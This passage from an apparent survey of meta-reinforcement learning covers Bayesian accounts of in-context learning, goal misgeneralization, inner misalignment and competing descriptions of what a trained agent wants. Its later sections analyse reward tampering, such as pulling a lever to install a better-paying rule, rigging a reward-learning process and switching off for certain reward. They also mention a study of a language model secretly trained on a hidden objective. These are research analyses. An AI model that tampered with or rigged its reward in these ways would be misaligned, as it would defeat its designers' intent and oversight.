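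*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trained transformer acts like a Bayesian agent in practice. The first test changed the record of pulls and payouts but kept each machine's number of pulls and total payout the same, for instance by sorting the payouts from lowest to highest. Those two numbers are the sufficient statistics, so a Bayesian agent would give the same action probabilities before and after the change. The transformer's probabilities shifted systematically in every setting, with records of 25 to 500 pulls.

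The second test used two versions of the model that also predict payouts. Chen and colleagues had each version extend a record with its own predicted pulls and payouts, then compared its action probabilities before and after. For a posterior sampler, the two must be equal on average, because a Bayesian's expected future beliefs equal its current ones. One version failed in every case and the other in all but two.

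Even so, in one group of tasks a model that failed both tests earned almost as much as exact posterior sampling. Good returns therefore don't prove that a network updates its beliefs as a Bayesian would. A network built so that order could not affect it still failed when the experimenters replaced individual payouts while keeping the averages about the same.

These findings limit the Bayesian description but do not overturn the 2020 result. With 5,000 samples per test, even a small deviation is detectable, so the tiny p-values indicate that a deviation exists, not that it is large. A record with the payouts in ascending order would also almost never come up in training, so training does little to shape how the networks behave on one. These transformers also learned from labeled examples, whereas the slot-machine networks of Mikulik and colleagues learned from reward. Still, memory matches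 Bayesian belief only loosely in both kinds of network.

### Changing the agent's attitude to uncertainty

A Bayes-adaptive agent maximizes only the average return. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) showed that designers can produce agents with other attitudes to returns by changing the experience that training generates.

They began with risk, where the probabilities are known but the result is not. During training, they made the environment respond to the agent's own estimates of value. If T(o | a) is the normal probability of outcome o after action a, and V(o) is the value the agent assigns to that outcome, the altered probability is

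ρ(o | a) ∝ T(o | a) · exp(βV(o))

When β is negative, outcomes that the agent values highly become rarer, as if the environment were working against it. When β is positive they become more common. For small β, the agent's estimate of an action's value comes out as approximately

Q(a) ≈ E[V] + β Var[V]

so a negative β penalizes variance and a positive one favors it.

Suppose the rule applies to the totals in the two-pull example, where the gamble on the unknown machine yields 2 or 0.55. With β at −1, the good result occurs in 19 percent of training trials instead of 50 percent. The average for the unknown machine falls from 1.275 to about 0.83, so the safe machine, which guarantees 1.10, becomes the better choice. The training algorithm still maximizes average reward, but over a less favorable set of experiences. When the agent later faces the normal odds, it still chooses the safe machine.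 An observer could not tell from this behavior alone whether the agent is averse to variance or expects bad luck.

The experiments used urns of ten marbles, where green marbles gave a reward of 1, white 0 and red −1. The agent chose between an urn of white marbles and a mixed urn. At β = −1 it usually chose the white urn, and it chose the mixed urn more often as β rose. At β = 0 it was close to neutral, but not exactly.

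Ambiguity is a different kind of uncertainty, in which the agent doesn't know the probabilities at all. To make an agent respond to it, Grau-Moya and colleagues first trained 20 networks separately on red, white and green marbles. The networks gave similar estimates for urns of familiar marbles but varied more for urns with a new color, so the spread of their estimates indicated novelty. The researchers then trained another network, the top policy, to choose between urns using only the average and spread of these estimates. Its training included blue marbles, which the 20 networks had never seen.

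The reward for blue marbles determined what the top policy learned to do about disagreement. In the test, the urns contained yellow marbles, which were new to every part of the system. If the blue reward had been −1, the agent avoided urns with many yellow marbles, and if it had been 1 or 2, the agent sought them out. The same method worked in a small grid world where the agent collected marbles. Agents with good experience of novelty picked up more of the unfamiliar gray marbles than agents with bad experience.

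Caution and boldness in these agents thus come from the training protocol. Ordinary meta-training does not determine how an agent behaves in unfamiliar situations, but the ambiguity experiments show that designers can influence this behavior by giving the agent practice with novelty. This works only to the extent that the signal the agent receives, here the estimates of the 20 networks, is similar in new situations and in practice.

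### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) reports the largest test of meta-RL in this line of work. The team trained an agent called AdA in simulated 3D worlds with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal, such as bringing two objects together, and rules about what happens when certain objects meet. For example, two objects might vanish and a new one appear in their place. AdA receives a first-person camera view, a code for its goal, and its most recent reward, but some or all of the rules may be hidden. It therefore already knows what earns reward and mostly has to find out how the world works.

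In training, a trial consisted of one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each. (The Adaptive Agents Team use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) The version for single-player tasks had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. AdA did better with more episodes on over 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution. In one task, combining the wrong objects leads to a dead end. AdA spent the first episodes trying combinations, and after it found the right one, it became faster at carrying it out.

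Nobody can calculate the Bayes-adaptive policy for a world this large, so the team compared AdA with a copy that had trained further on the test tasks. That copy already has experience of each task, so it resembles the "knows θ" policy in the earlier table more than the Bayes-adaptive one. Even a perfect Bayesian agent would usually score lower than the copy in its first episode, because it would still have to discover the rules. The gap between AdA and the copy therefore doesn't measure how far AdA is from the optimum.

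It is also unclear which prior to use when computing the Bayesian optimum. AdA learned much better when an automatic curriculum selected tasks at the edge of its ability than when it trained on tasks drawn uniformly. The curriculum kept changing which tasks the agent saw, so the distribution it trained on differed from the one its designers specified.

The team did establish which conditions improve adaptation. A recurrent network without attention, the mechanism transformers use to look back at earlier inputs, failed to adapt in these worlds. Larger models, longer memories and a larger pool of tasks all helped, and larger models gained more from the larger pool. Results for trials of up to 1,500 steps kept improving as the memory's theoretical reach grew from 1,800 steps to 4,200, so a network evidently doesn't always make good use of a memory long enough to hold the information it needs.

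The team also compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-made tasks. With practice, AdA's scores rose about as steeply as the players', although the players reported lag that may have lowered theirs. People could solve one task that AdA could not, which requires using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in AdA's training worlds, so training rarely rewarded AdA for considering them.

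AdA did adapt to many tasks it had never seen. Moeini and colleagues suggest that recent systems of this kind run a more general learning algorithm inside the network, rather than only matching a new task to the nearest one from training. As evidence, they cite a 2023 experiment in which transformers trained on the learning histories of other agents did nearly as well as standard algorithms on slot machines designed to defeat the strategies that had worked in training. They consider it an open problem why these systems generalize better. Matching and general learning can produce the same near-optimal behavior on familiar tasks, and differ only when the task is new.

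## Inferring a reward that the agent never sees

Most of the agents described so far received their reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed that input, their network's performance fell to chance, because nothing else it observed distinguished a good machine from a bad one. But an agent can adapt without observing a reward if its other observations contain the same information. In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike calls this setting "rewardless meta-RL" and uses it to define what it means for such an agent to have the wrong goal.

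### Leike's bandit

Training works as it does in *RL²*, except that the agent receives no rewards as input. The training algorithm adds up the rewards at the end of the trial and uses the total to update the weights, so reward is credited but not displayed. To do well, the policy has to learn which observations go with reward.

Leike's simplest case is a slot-machine problem, or bandit. Each pull returns a list of numbers o, and the hidden reward is r = f(o), where f is the same function in every task. The agent observes only o, while the training algorithm uses r. At test time the machines work as before, but the values of o come from a different distribution. The network learned to approximate f only for the values in its training data, so its reward estimates for the new values may be wrong, and the agent may then efficiently choose the wrong machine.

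Leike defines a policy as inner misaligned if "its implicitly represented reward function doesn't match the desired reward function" on the task at test time. He uses "implicitly" to mean that people may be unable to find or inspect this function inside the network.

Since f never changes in this bandit, the outer loop can store an approximation of it in the weights. Within a trial, the agent only has to find out what each machine shows. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this setting "unsupervised meta-testing" and notes that its tasks differ only in how the world responds to actions. One early method, *NoRML* (2019), uses rewards in training to learn a function that scores each step from the state, the action and the next state. The agent later adapts to a new task using these scores in place of rewards.

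In Leike's board-game example, a language model learns new games from their written rules. The goal changes from game to game, so the model's weights have to store a way of working out the winning condition from the rules rather than a single winning condition. Leike adds that the model could cause its own failure. If it used toxic language, some players would leave, and their replacements might prefer games whose rules it misreads.

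### An example with two lamps

Suppose two machines each have a red lamp and a blue lamp. A pull shows which of the machine's lamps light up, so o consists of two numbers, each 1 or 0. The hidden reward is 1 if the red lamp lights up and 0 otherwise. In every trial, one machine always lights its red lamp and the other never does, and the same is true of the blue lamps. In 98 percent of training trials, the same machine lights both lamps.

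The agent gets one practice pull that earns nothing, and then nine pulls that count. It can learn all it needs from the practice pull, because if the red lamp stays dark on one machine, it must light up on the other. The table compares a policy that follows the red lamp with one that follows the blue lamp.

| Free pull shows | Share of training trials | Following red | Following blue |
|---|---|---|---|
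| Red on, blue on | 49% | Stay | Stay |
| Red off, blue off | 49% | Switch | Switch |
| Red on, blue off | 1% | Stay | Switch |
| Red off, blue on | 1% | Switch | Stay |

Following the red lamp earns 9 in every trial. Following the blue lamp earns 9 when the lamps agree and 0 when they don't. The lamps agree in 98% of training trials, so following blue earns an average of 0.98 × 9 = 8.82 in training, or 98% of the best possible return. If the lamps later agree in only half of trials, the average falls to 4.5, or 50% of the best. The agent is as capable as before and still finds the machine with the blue lamp after a single pull.

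A fully optimized policy would follow red, because the last two rows of the table have a probability above zero. But real training often stops short of the optimum. On the largest slot-machine problem in Duan and colleagues' paper, the network earned about 5 percent less than the Gittins index, a bigger gap than the 2 percent here. If the lamps agreed in every training trial, following blue would also be optimal.

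Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let α be the share of training tasks in which pursuing a proxy goal, such as the blue lamp, leads to worse behavior than pursuing the true goal, and let β be the share of such tasks after deployment. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, suppose that training finds some policy within ε of the best, and that pursuing the proxy can lose more than C in each of these deployment tasks. If α ≤ ε, training might find a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and has an expected loss of more than βC after deployment. In the lamp example, α is 0.02, β is 0.5, and following blue loses the entire return whenever the lamps disagree.

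The theorem shows that such a policy can exist, but whether training finds it depends on the network and the training algorithm. In the maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents trained in the standard way needed about 1 to 10 percent of levels to separate the two goals before they learned the right one, so 2 percent might or might not be enough. When training never separates two goals, the choice between them can look arbitrary. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time.

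### A reward function, a task label or an action

An agent that follows the red lamp could be using a reward function ("a lit red lamp earns reward"), a task label, which is a value of θ ("machine A has the working red lamp"), or only the best action ("pull machine A"). All three lead to the same pulls in training.

Leike writes that the policy will do well only if it learns a representation of the training-time reward function. This is right in the sense that the agent's choices have to depend on o in the way that f requires. If the agent could inspect many machines before choosing one, it would have to pick the one with the highest f(o). But the network doesn't need a separate component that computes f, because it can map "red on" directly to "stay".

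Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) work out what an agent's memory has to keep when the policy doesn't observe rewards, in *Bridging State and History Representations*. They rank four kinds of memory by how much each must distinguish. The most detailed is a belief, which predicts both the expected reward and the next observation. In the lamp example, a belief has to separate all four rows of the table, because each row predicts different lights on later pulls.

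A less detailed memory predicts the expected reward and its own next state. It can represent "red on, blue on" and "red on, blue off" the same way, since the blue lamp has no effect on reward. A memory can also keep only the value of each action, meaning the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. These values don't separate immediate reward from later reward. The least detailed memory keeps only the best action. If the good machine paid 1 in some trials and 3 in others, this memory could be the same in both, but a memory that kept values could not.

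Ni and colleagues prove that each kind of memory retains enough to determine the next one down, and that the reverse need not hold. To play optimally, an agent needs only to know the best action in each context and remember whatever will help it choose well later. In the coin and slot-machine problems of the previous section, it had to keep counts. After the free pull in the lamp example, it needs only one bit, which records whether to stay or switch. A network can therefore be Bayes-optimal without containing a reward function that anyone could isolate.

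Sometimes an observer can still reconstruct one. Ni and colleagues show that if a memory state z determines the value Q of each action and also predicts the next memory state z′, then the expected reward is

R(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[max Q(z′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Take the lamps with nine pulls left and no discount. Pulling the good machine has a value of 9, and pulling the other one has a value of 8, because eight good pulls can still follow. After either pull, the best value is 8. Subtracting gives rewards of 1 and 0, which are the correct ones, even though no part of the network outputs a reward. If the network holds only the best action, there are no values to subtract.

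A separate estimate of the goal isn't needed for optimal play, but it may make good play easier to learn. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help a simulated person build a house in a Minecraft-like world. Only the person can see the blueprint, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct block adds 1 to the credited reward and each incorrect one subtracts 1. A recurrent network trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, built about 0 percent of the house, because placing blocks mostly brought penalties early in training and the network learned to place almost none.

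Laidlaw and colleagues then added an output that estimates, for every position, the probability of each type of block in the blueprint. With this estimate and a search over possible plans, the assistant built 27 percent of the house. It did as well when they turned the search off after training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimate, because the new assistant also learned from the true blueprints, predicted the person's actions and used search during training. (The hidden tests of a programming task could take the place of the blueprint, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest.)

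*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* found a similar difference even when the agents could see their reward. In a version of the eleven-machine game where one machine's payout encodes the location of the best machine, an ordinary recurrent agent learned to pull the informative machine first but didn't use its payout consistently. The agent with added prediction modules learned the optimal policy.

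### Two related methods

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from another agent's behavior, usually assuming that this agent acts roughly optimally. In rewardless meta-RL, the training algorithm uses the rewards to update the policy, and the agent's evidence about the reward can be any observation, such as a lamp or a set of rules.

Meta-training and inverse reinforcement learning are similar when the evidence is another agent's behavior. *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) describes a helper that learns to maximize another agent's reward without access to the reward function. The helper infers the task from a few of the other agent's actions, and in some cases from that agent's inaction. Inverse reinforcement learning would estimate the reward function, while the helper's training produces a policy that may or may not contain such an estimate.

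In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues trained one network to produce intrinsic rewards for another. In each "lifetime" of many episodes, an agent starts with random weights and learns only from these rewards. The outer loop adjusts the reward network to maximize the agent's total reward from the actual task. The reward function is therefore a separate component that designers can reuse to train other agents. Unlike the policy in Leike's setting, the reward network also receives the task's true rewards as input.

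In one experiment, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return there. The task gave no reward for visiting new places, so the learned reward differed from the task's reward, but it still helped the agent get more of the task's reward. A mismatch between a represented reward function and the desired one is therefore not always harmful, which is a problem for a definition of misalignment based on such a mismatch.

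### Several reward functions for the same behavior

Even if an agent behaves correctly in all four rows of the lamp table, its choices do not determine a unique reward function. They fit a reward of 1 for the red lamp, or of 10. They also fit a reward of 1 for the red lamp plus 0.5 for the blue one, because this function still favors a machine with only its red lamp on over one with only its blue lamp on. If both machines lit their red lamps and only one lit its blue lamp, this function would favor the one with both lamps on, but no training trial is like that. Anyone who could see the credited rewards could rule this function out.

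In research on inverse reinforcement learning, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that this ambiguity extends to a reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any policy because it makes every action equally good. To exclude such cases, researchers can assume that the agent takes every optimal action with nonzero probability. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions then lead to the same optimal policy exactly when they differ by a transformation that preserves which actions are optimal.

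Behavior reveals more if the agent makes mistakes at random and makes costly ones less often, because the frequency of a mistake then indicates its cost. Two kinds of change to the reward function still leave the behavior the same. One moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. The other, potential shaping, adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except at the start and the end, so they don't change which actions are better.

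These results concern an agent whose policy is known in every state. Training determines a meta-trained agent's behavior only in the contexts it reached, so even more reward functions fit. Langosco and colleagues therefore describe an agent's apparent goal with a probability distribution over reward functions:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) P(R)

Here τ is the agent's observed behavior and P(R) is the observer's prior. Trials in which the lamps agree leave the odds between "red" and "blue" at their prior value, no matter how many the observer watches, but one trial in which the lamps disagree can settle the question.

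*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a goal as consistent with a model's behavior in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. This avoids having to look for a reward function inside the network, so the definition applies even to a network that stores only "stay" or "switch". Leike's definition does not clearly apply to such a network. A model can also have several consistent goals at once, and an agent that trained only on trials where the lamps agree has at least two.

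## Four descriptions of what such an agent wants

Training can leave open what kind of goal an agent has, as well as whether it follows a red lamp or a blue one. A meta-trained agent may want reward itself, something different in each task, one thing in the world that reward helps it find, or nothing.

The robot chef of Beck and colleagues can illustrate these possibilities. Suppose it works for one customer per trial and cooks ten dishes. After each dish the customer enters a rating from 0 to 10, which the robot sees on a screen and the training algorithm credits. Some customers like hot food and others like mild food, so θ is the customer's taste. After two or three ratings, the trained robot has worked out that this customer likes hot food, and it makes chili from then on. Four descriptions fit this behavior:

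- A: The robot has one standing goal, to get whatever earns reward here. It wants high ratings in every kitchen, and chili is a means to them in this one.
- B: The robot has a new goal in each task. Reward cues pick out the goal, and the robot then pursues it for itself. In this kitchen it wants to make chili.
- C: The robot has one fixed goal in the world, and reward is evidence about how to reach it. It wants customers to enjoy their food, and the ratings show what this customer enjoys.
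- D: The robot has no goal. Its weights turn each context into an action, and training selected weights that do this well.

Some systems fit A or C by design. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers secretly trained a language model to do whatever it thought reward models would rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were flawed. Reward models are networks that score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic tested a replica of this model on flaws the replica learned about only from its context. This is a good test for A because a model that had only memorized a list of flaws would have no reason to use the new information.

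For C, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) presents agents that treat the reward function they receive as evidence of what its designer wants. The designer wrote the function with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence only about those. When such an agent encounters a new type of terrain, it plans cautiously instead of trusting the function.

Description B is a natural fit for the picture-choosing network of Wang and colleagues, since the rewarded picture changes from trial to trial. The case for D starts from the fact that a thing can serve a purpose without having a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. The paper calls a system an optimizer only if it searches through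 possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this standard, a network that maps "red on" directly to "stay" has no goal, however well it plays. The paper also cites *RL²* as evidence that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, so a meta-trained network may or may not be an optimizer.

### Why training behavior fits all four

Under A, the agent has a single utility function U(θ, τ), which scores a trajectory τ by the standard of whichever task θ the agent is in. Under B, it has a family of utility functions u₁, u₂ and so on, one for each task. Setting uᵢ(τ) = U(θᵢ, τ) turns the single function into a family, or the family into a single function. The expected utility of a policy π is then

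under A: Σ p(θᵢ) Σ P(τ | θᵢ, π) U(θᵢ, τ)

under B: Σ p(θᵢ) Σ P(τ | θᵢ, π) uᵢ(τ)

The sums are equal term by term for every policy, so the same policy maximizes both. If U is the return, both also equal the training objective J.

This argument assumes that the task stays fixed throughout a trial and that the agent cannot affect it. Suppose instead that the agent can change the rule partway through, and let θₜ be the rule in force at step t. If credit follows the rule in force, an agent that wants reward adds up r(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ). An agent that took its goal from the original rule adds up r(θ₀, sₜ, aₜ). The two totals differ by

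Δ(π) = E[ Σ r(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ) − Σ r(θ₀, sₜ, aₜ) ]

which is zero for every policy that leaves the rule alone. If no policy can change the rule, no behavior can reveal the difference.

Description B also needs the task-specific utilities to share a scale. Suppose two tasks are equally likely. In task one, the first machine gives a reward of 1 and the second gives nothing. In task two, the first gives nothing and the second gives 0.8. With one pull and no information about the task, the first machine has an expected value of 0.5 and the second 0.4, so the best policy picks the first. Doubling u₂, the utility for task two, doesn't change which machine is best in each task, but it raises the second machine's expected value to 0.8, so the best policy now picks the second. A family of goals therefore matches the trained policy only if the goals have the right weights relative to one another. The weights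 stop mattering once the agent has identified its task.

For C, let W(θ, τ) be the enjoyment that a trajectory τ brings to a customer with taste θ. If W equals the return on every trajectory that training can produce, C leads to the same policy too. The robot's behavior can reveal a difference only where ratings don't match enjoyment. C covers many goals, since ratings may correlate with empty plates or repeat visits as well as with enjoyment.

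As for D, any policy is optimal for some utility function. Hubinger and colleagues mention one that gives 1 if the system takes the action it actually takes and 0 otherwise. Even a bottle cap maximizes this function, so finding a utility function that fits an agent doesn't show that it has a goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing how well two mixtures explain the agent's behavior in new situations. One contains agents that each pursue some objective, and the other contains "devices", which are mechanisms without objectives. If the mixture of agents makes the observed trajectories more probable, the behavior counts as goal-directed. The result depends on which agents and devices the mixtures contain, but the comparison can produce evidence against D.

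### Four cases outside training

The descriptions lead to different behavior in some situations that ordinary meta-training leaves out.

Suppose the robot knows that its screen is faulty and shows a 10 for every dish, while the training algorithm still receives the customer's real ratings. A robot that wants the ratings has to find other evidence of them, such as an empty plate. A robot that wants customers to enjoy their food also looks at the plate. A robot that has already adopted the goal of making chili just makes chili. All three ignore the screen, so ignoring it is poor evidence that a robot has any particular one of these goals.

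The answer for A depends on what counts as reward. The word could refer to any link in a causal chain: the result the designers intended, the rule they implemented, the number that rule produces, the number on the screen, or the update of the weights. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) distinguishes the observed training reward from the intended reward, which the agent never sees, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the implemented reward function from the intended one. An agent that wanted the number on the screen would have no reason to fix a screen stuck at 10. If all the links agree throughout training, training doesn't favor one over another. Below, "wants reward" means "wants credited reward."

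Suppose someone tells the robot that this trial will not count. If a robot that wants ratings is certain of this, every dish is equally good to it. But if it thinks there is a probability q that the trial does count, the expected return of each plan is q times its usual value, so their order doesn't change. With q at 0.01, a chili that would normally earn 8 is worth 0.08 and a mild curry that would earn 3 is worth 0.03, so the robot still makes chili. Normal work in an unscored trial is therefore only weak evidence against A. A better test adds an option whose reward is certain to count. A robot that wants reward will switch itself off if doing so earns a certain 0.1, since 0.1 is more than 0.08. A robot that wants to make chili, or wants the customer to enjoy dinner, will keep cooking.

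The robot might also get to choose its next kitchen. In the first kitchen, the customer would rate the robot's food 9 and could otherwise get a meal worth 8 from a restaurant. In the second, the customer would rate the food 5 and could otherwise get a meal worth 1. A robot that wants ratings chooses the first kitchen, where it gets a 9 instead of a 5. A robot that wants customers to eat well chooses the second, because the two customers' meals are then worth 8 + 5 = 13 in total, compared with 9 + 1 = 10. A robot that still wants to make chili chooses whichever kitchen lets it make the most chili. The robot would make these choices only if its goal extended beyond the current trial. Ordinary meta-training adds up reward within a trial, so it never credits the choice of the next kitchen.

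In the last case, the agent can change the rule that determines reward. The table gives the answers for all four.

| Case | A: get reward | B: this task's goal | C: fixed goal in the world | D: no goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the display is broken | Looks for other signs of credit | Keeps its goal, or needs another cue if it has none yet | Looks for other evidence about the world | Ignores the display only if training happened to produce this |
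| It hears that this trial will not count | Indifferent if certain, otherwise works as usual unless something else surely pays more | Works as usual | Works as usual | Does whatever its weights produce for this message |
| It may choose its next task | Takes the one with the highest expected reward | Takes the one that best serves its present goal | Takes the one where it can do the most for its goal | Choice may follow no pattern |
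| It can change which rule applies | Installs a better-paying rule if credit follows it | Leaves the rule alone | Leaves the rule alone unless the change itself serves its goal | May or may not, whatever it did in the other cases |

Under A, B or C, an agent's answers should all fit a single goal. For example, an agent that picks its next kitchen for the ratings should also install a rule that gives higher ratings. If its answers fit no single goal, or change with the wording of the situation, D is the better description.

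### A lever that changes the rule

Suppose an agent has ten rounds left. The present rule rewards a difficult action, which yields 0.3 per round on average. A lever costs one round and installs a rule that rewards an easier action, which yields 0.9 per round. Neither rule gives anything for the other's action. The totals depend on which rule the training algorithm uses for credit after the pull:

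| Behavior | Credit follows the new rule | Credit stays with the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the lever | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Pull, then take the easy action | 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 | 0 |
| Pull, then keep to the difficult action | 0 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |

An agent that wants reward should pull the lever if credit follows the new rule, because 8.1 is more than 3.0. If credit stays with the old rule, pulling gains nothing, so the agent should leave the lever alone. If it is unsure, it should pull and switch when the probability that credit follows the new rule is above 3.0/8.1, or about 0.37.

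An agent that has adopted the old rule's goal uses the right-hand column whatever happens to credit, so it never pulls the lever. An agent with a fixed goal in the world also has no reason to pull the lever if it only changes how someone calculates reward. For example, a robot that wants customers to enjoy their food doesn't achieve that by rewriting the rating form. But it might well pull a lever that changed the customers' taste to something easier to cook.

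Training can separate some of these descriptions, but only if it includes levers. When credit follows the new rule, a policy that pulls the lever earns 5.1 more than one that doesn't, so training pushes the agent to pull, and B no longer fits. When credit stays with the old rule, training pushes the agent to leave the lever alone, and A, B and C all still fit.

The choice between the two columns also comes up when the rule is a person's changing preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers feedback from the person's reward function at each moment and feedback from their initial one. A trained system that can tell which θ holds may be able to plan to bring about the most advantageous θ.

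An ordinary part of the environment can give an agent a way to change its reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* describes a grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The agent can also walk to tiles that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. In *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), a robot hands out wristbands at an event and later sells drinks to people who wear them. It gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. Its designers want its reward to depend on who has a wristband without giving it a motive to influence who gets one.

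### What Bayesian theory says about such agents

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, studied agents that have a belief ξ about their environment and a utility function ũ over histories of actions and observations. The value of a policy is its expected utility under the belief:

V = E[ũ | do(π)], with the expectation taken under ξ

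For a standard reinforcement learner, ũ is the discounted sum of the rewards it observes. This is description A, if "reward" means the displayed reward. A different ũ could represent the other goals, since the framework puts few limits on the function.

Everitt and Hutter also let the environment change the agent itself, including its reward function. An agent can then predict its future either by assuming that it will always follow its present policy or by allowing for the possibility that its actions will change that policy. Suppose pulling the lever brings 0.5 under the old rule but makes the agent pursue the easy action from then on. If the agent judges by the old rule and ignores the change in itself, it expects 0.5 + 2.7 = 3.2 from pulling, which is more than the 3.0 it expects from not pulling. If it foresees the change, it expects only 0.5, because it will spend the other nine rounds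 on something the old rule doesn't reward. So an agent that cares only about its original goal may still pull the lever if it fails to predict what it will want afterwards.

These results derive behavior from a known utility function, whereas with a meta-trained agent we know the behavior and are asking what the utility function is. Everitt and Hutter themselves warn against concluding too much about practical agents from Bayesian results, because practical agents' updates are not perfectly Bayesian.

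### Influencing the reward while learning it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyzed agents that learn their reward function and maximize it at the same time. A learning process in their sense gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h. The agent values a policy by the reward function that it will have learned at the end:

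V = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h)

In Armstrong and colleagues' main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which brings a reward of 10, or a doctor, which brings 1. The first answer is final. If both parents would give the same answer, the child can only discover a fact about the world. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process uninfluenceable, and it works like Bayesian updating. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable, because the expected reward function depends on the child's policy.

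Rigging can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by doing so and only 1 by asking the father, even though asking the mother is worse for a future banker and for a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never accepts such a loss if its process is unriggable, meaning that no policy changes the expected reward function. For any riggable process, they prove that some relabeling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy accept one.

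In a small grid world version of the example, the agent could walk to a parent to ask, or go straight to the money or the stethoscope, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. An agent that hadn't asked was undecided between the careers. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask and went straight for the money. This had a nominal value of 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9, but the agent earned −0.1 by the reward function it would have learned by asking. A comparison agent used the answer the mother would have given under a fixed default policy, whatever the agent actually did. It went for the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

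An agent can sometimes manipulate even an unriggable process. In another example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can take an action that makes it earn reward if its side loses instead. Either way, the reward function has a one-half chance of favoring white, so the process is unriggable. The agent still prefers to be rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is easy.

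The lever case is riggable if credit follows the new rule, and the reward function is uninfluenceable if credit stays with the rule in force at the start. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the same point with an agent that maximizes whatever reward function is written in an envelope. If someone wrote it an hour ago, the agent cannot affect it, but if someone will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own. They add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

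The child also complicates description B. It settles on one career after one answer, just as an agent under B settles on one goal in each task. But it chooses whom to ask by comparing the rewards of the goals it could end up with, so it also has a lasting concern with reward, as an agent under A does. An agent fully fits B only if it lets the cues set its goal without first seeking out cues that point to an easy goal.

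A learning process can also be described equivalently by a single reward function over complete histories, which averages R(h) over the reward functions R that the agent might have learned. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from this combined function whether the process was riggable. Knowing what an agent maximizes is therefore not enough to tell whether it is learning its goal or choosing it.

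### Showing the agent a misleading reward

Evan Hubinger proposed a direct experiment in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* in 2019. The experimenter trains an agent with memory that sees the reward from its previous step. At test time, the experimenter alters the displayed reward and measures whether the agent still pursues the original reward or switches to the altered one. For comparison, a second agent never sees its reward, and a third sees in advance the reward each action would bring.

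The experiment is based on a distinction Hubinger and colleagues draw between internalizing an objective and modeling it. If training has built the goal into the weights, then when the reward is altered, the agent should keep pursuing the original reward or do badly on both rewards. If the agent reads its goal from its observations, it should do well on the altered reward and badly on the original one.

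This test can distinguish an agent that always follows the red lamp from one that follows the number on a display. It is less useful for distinguishing A, B and C, because in all three the agent learns something from the display. If the agent has no reason to suspect the display is false, a wish for reward, a goal set by reward cues and a goal for which reward is evidence can all lead it to the same wrong machine. A stronger test would train the agent on displays that sometimes fail, give it another way to detect a failure, and then make the displays fail.

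Nobody seems to have published the full comparison, but some experiments come close. In one simulation of a rat experiment, a meta-trained recurrent network chose between a safe machine that always paid 1 and a risky machine that sometimes paid 4. One of its inputs indicated whether each payout was better or worse than expected. The network chose the risky machine less often when the experimenters lowered this signal after wins on that machine, and more often when they raised it after losses. The weights were fixed, so the false signal acted only as information. The network had no other guide to the payouts, so its response is compatible with all four descriptions.

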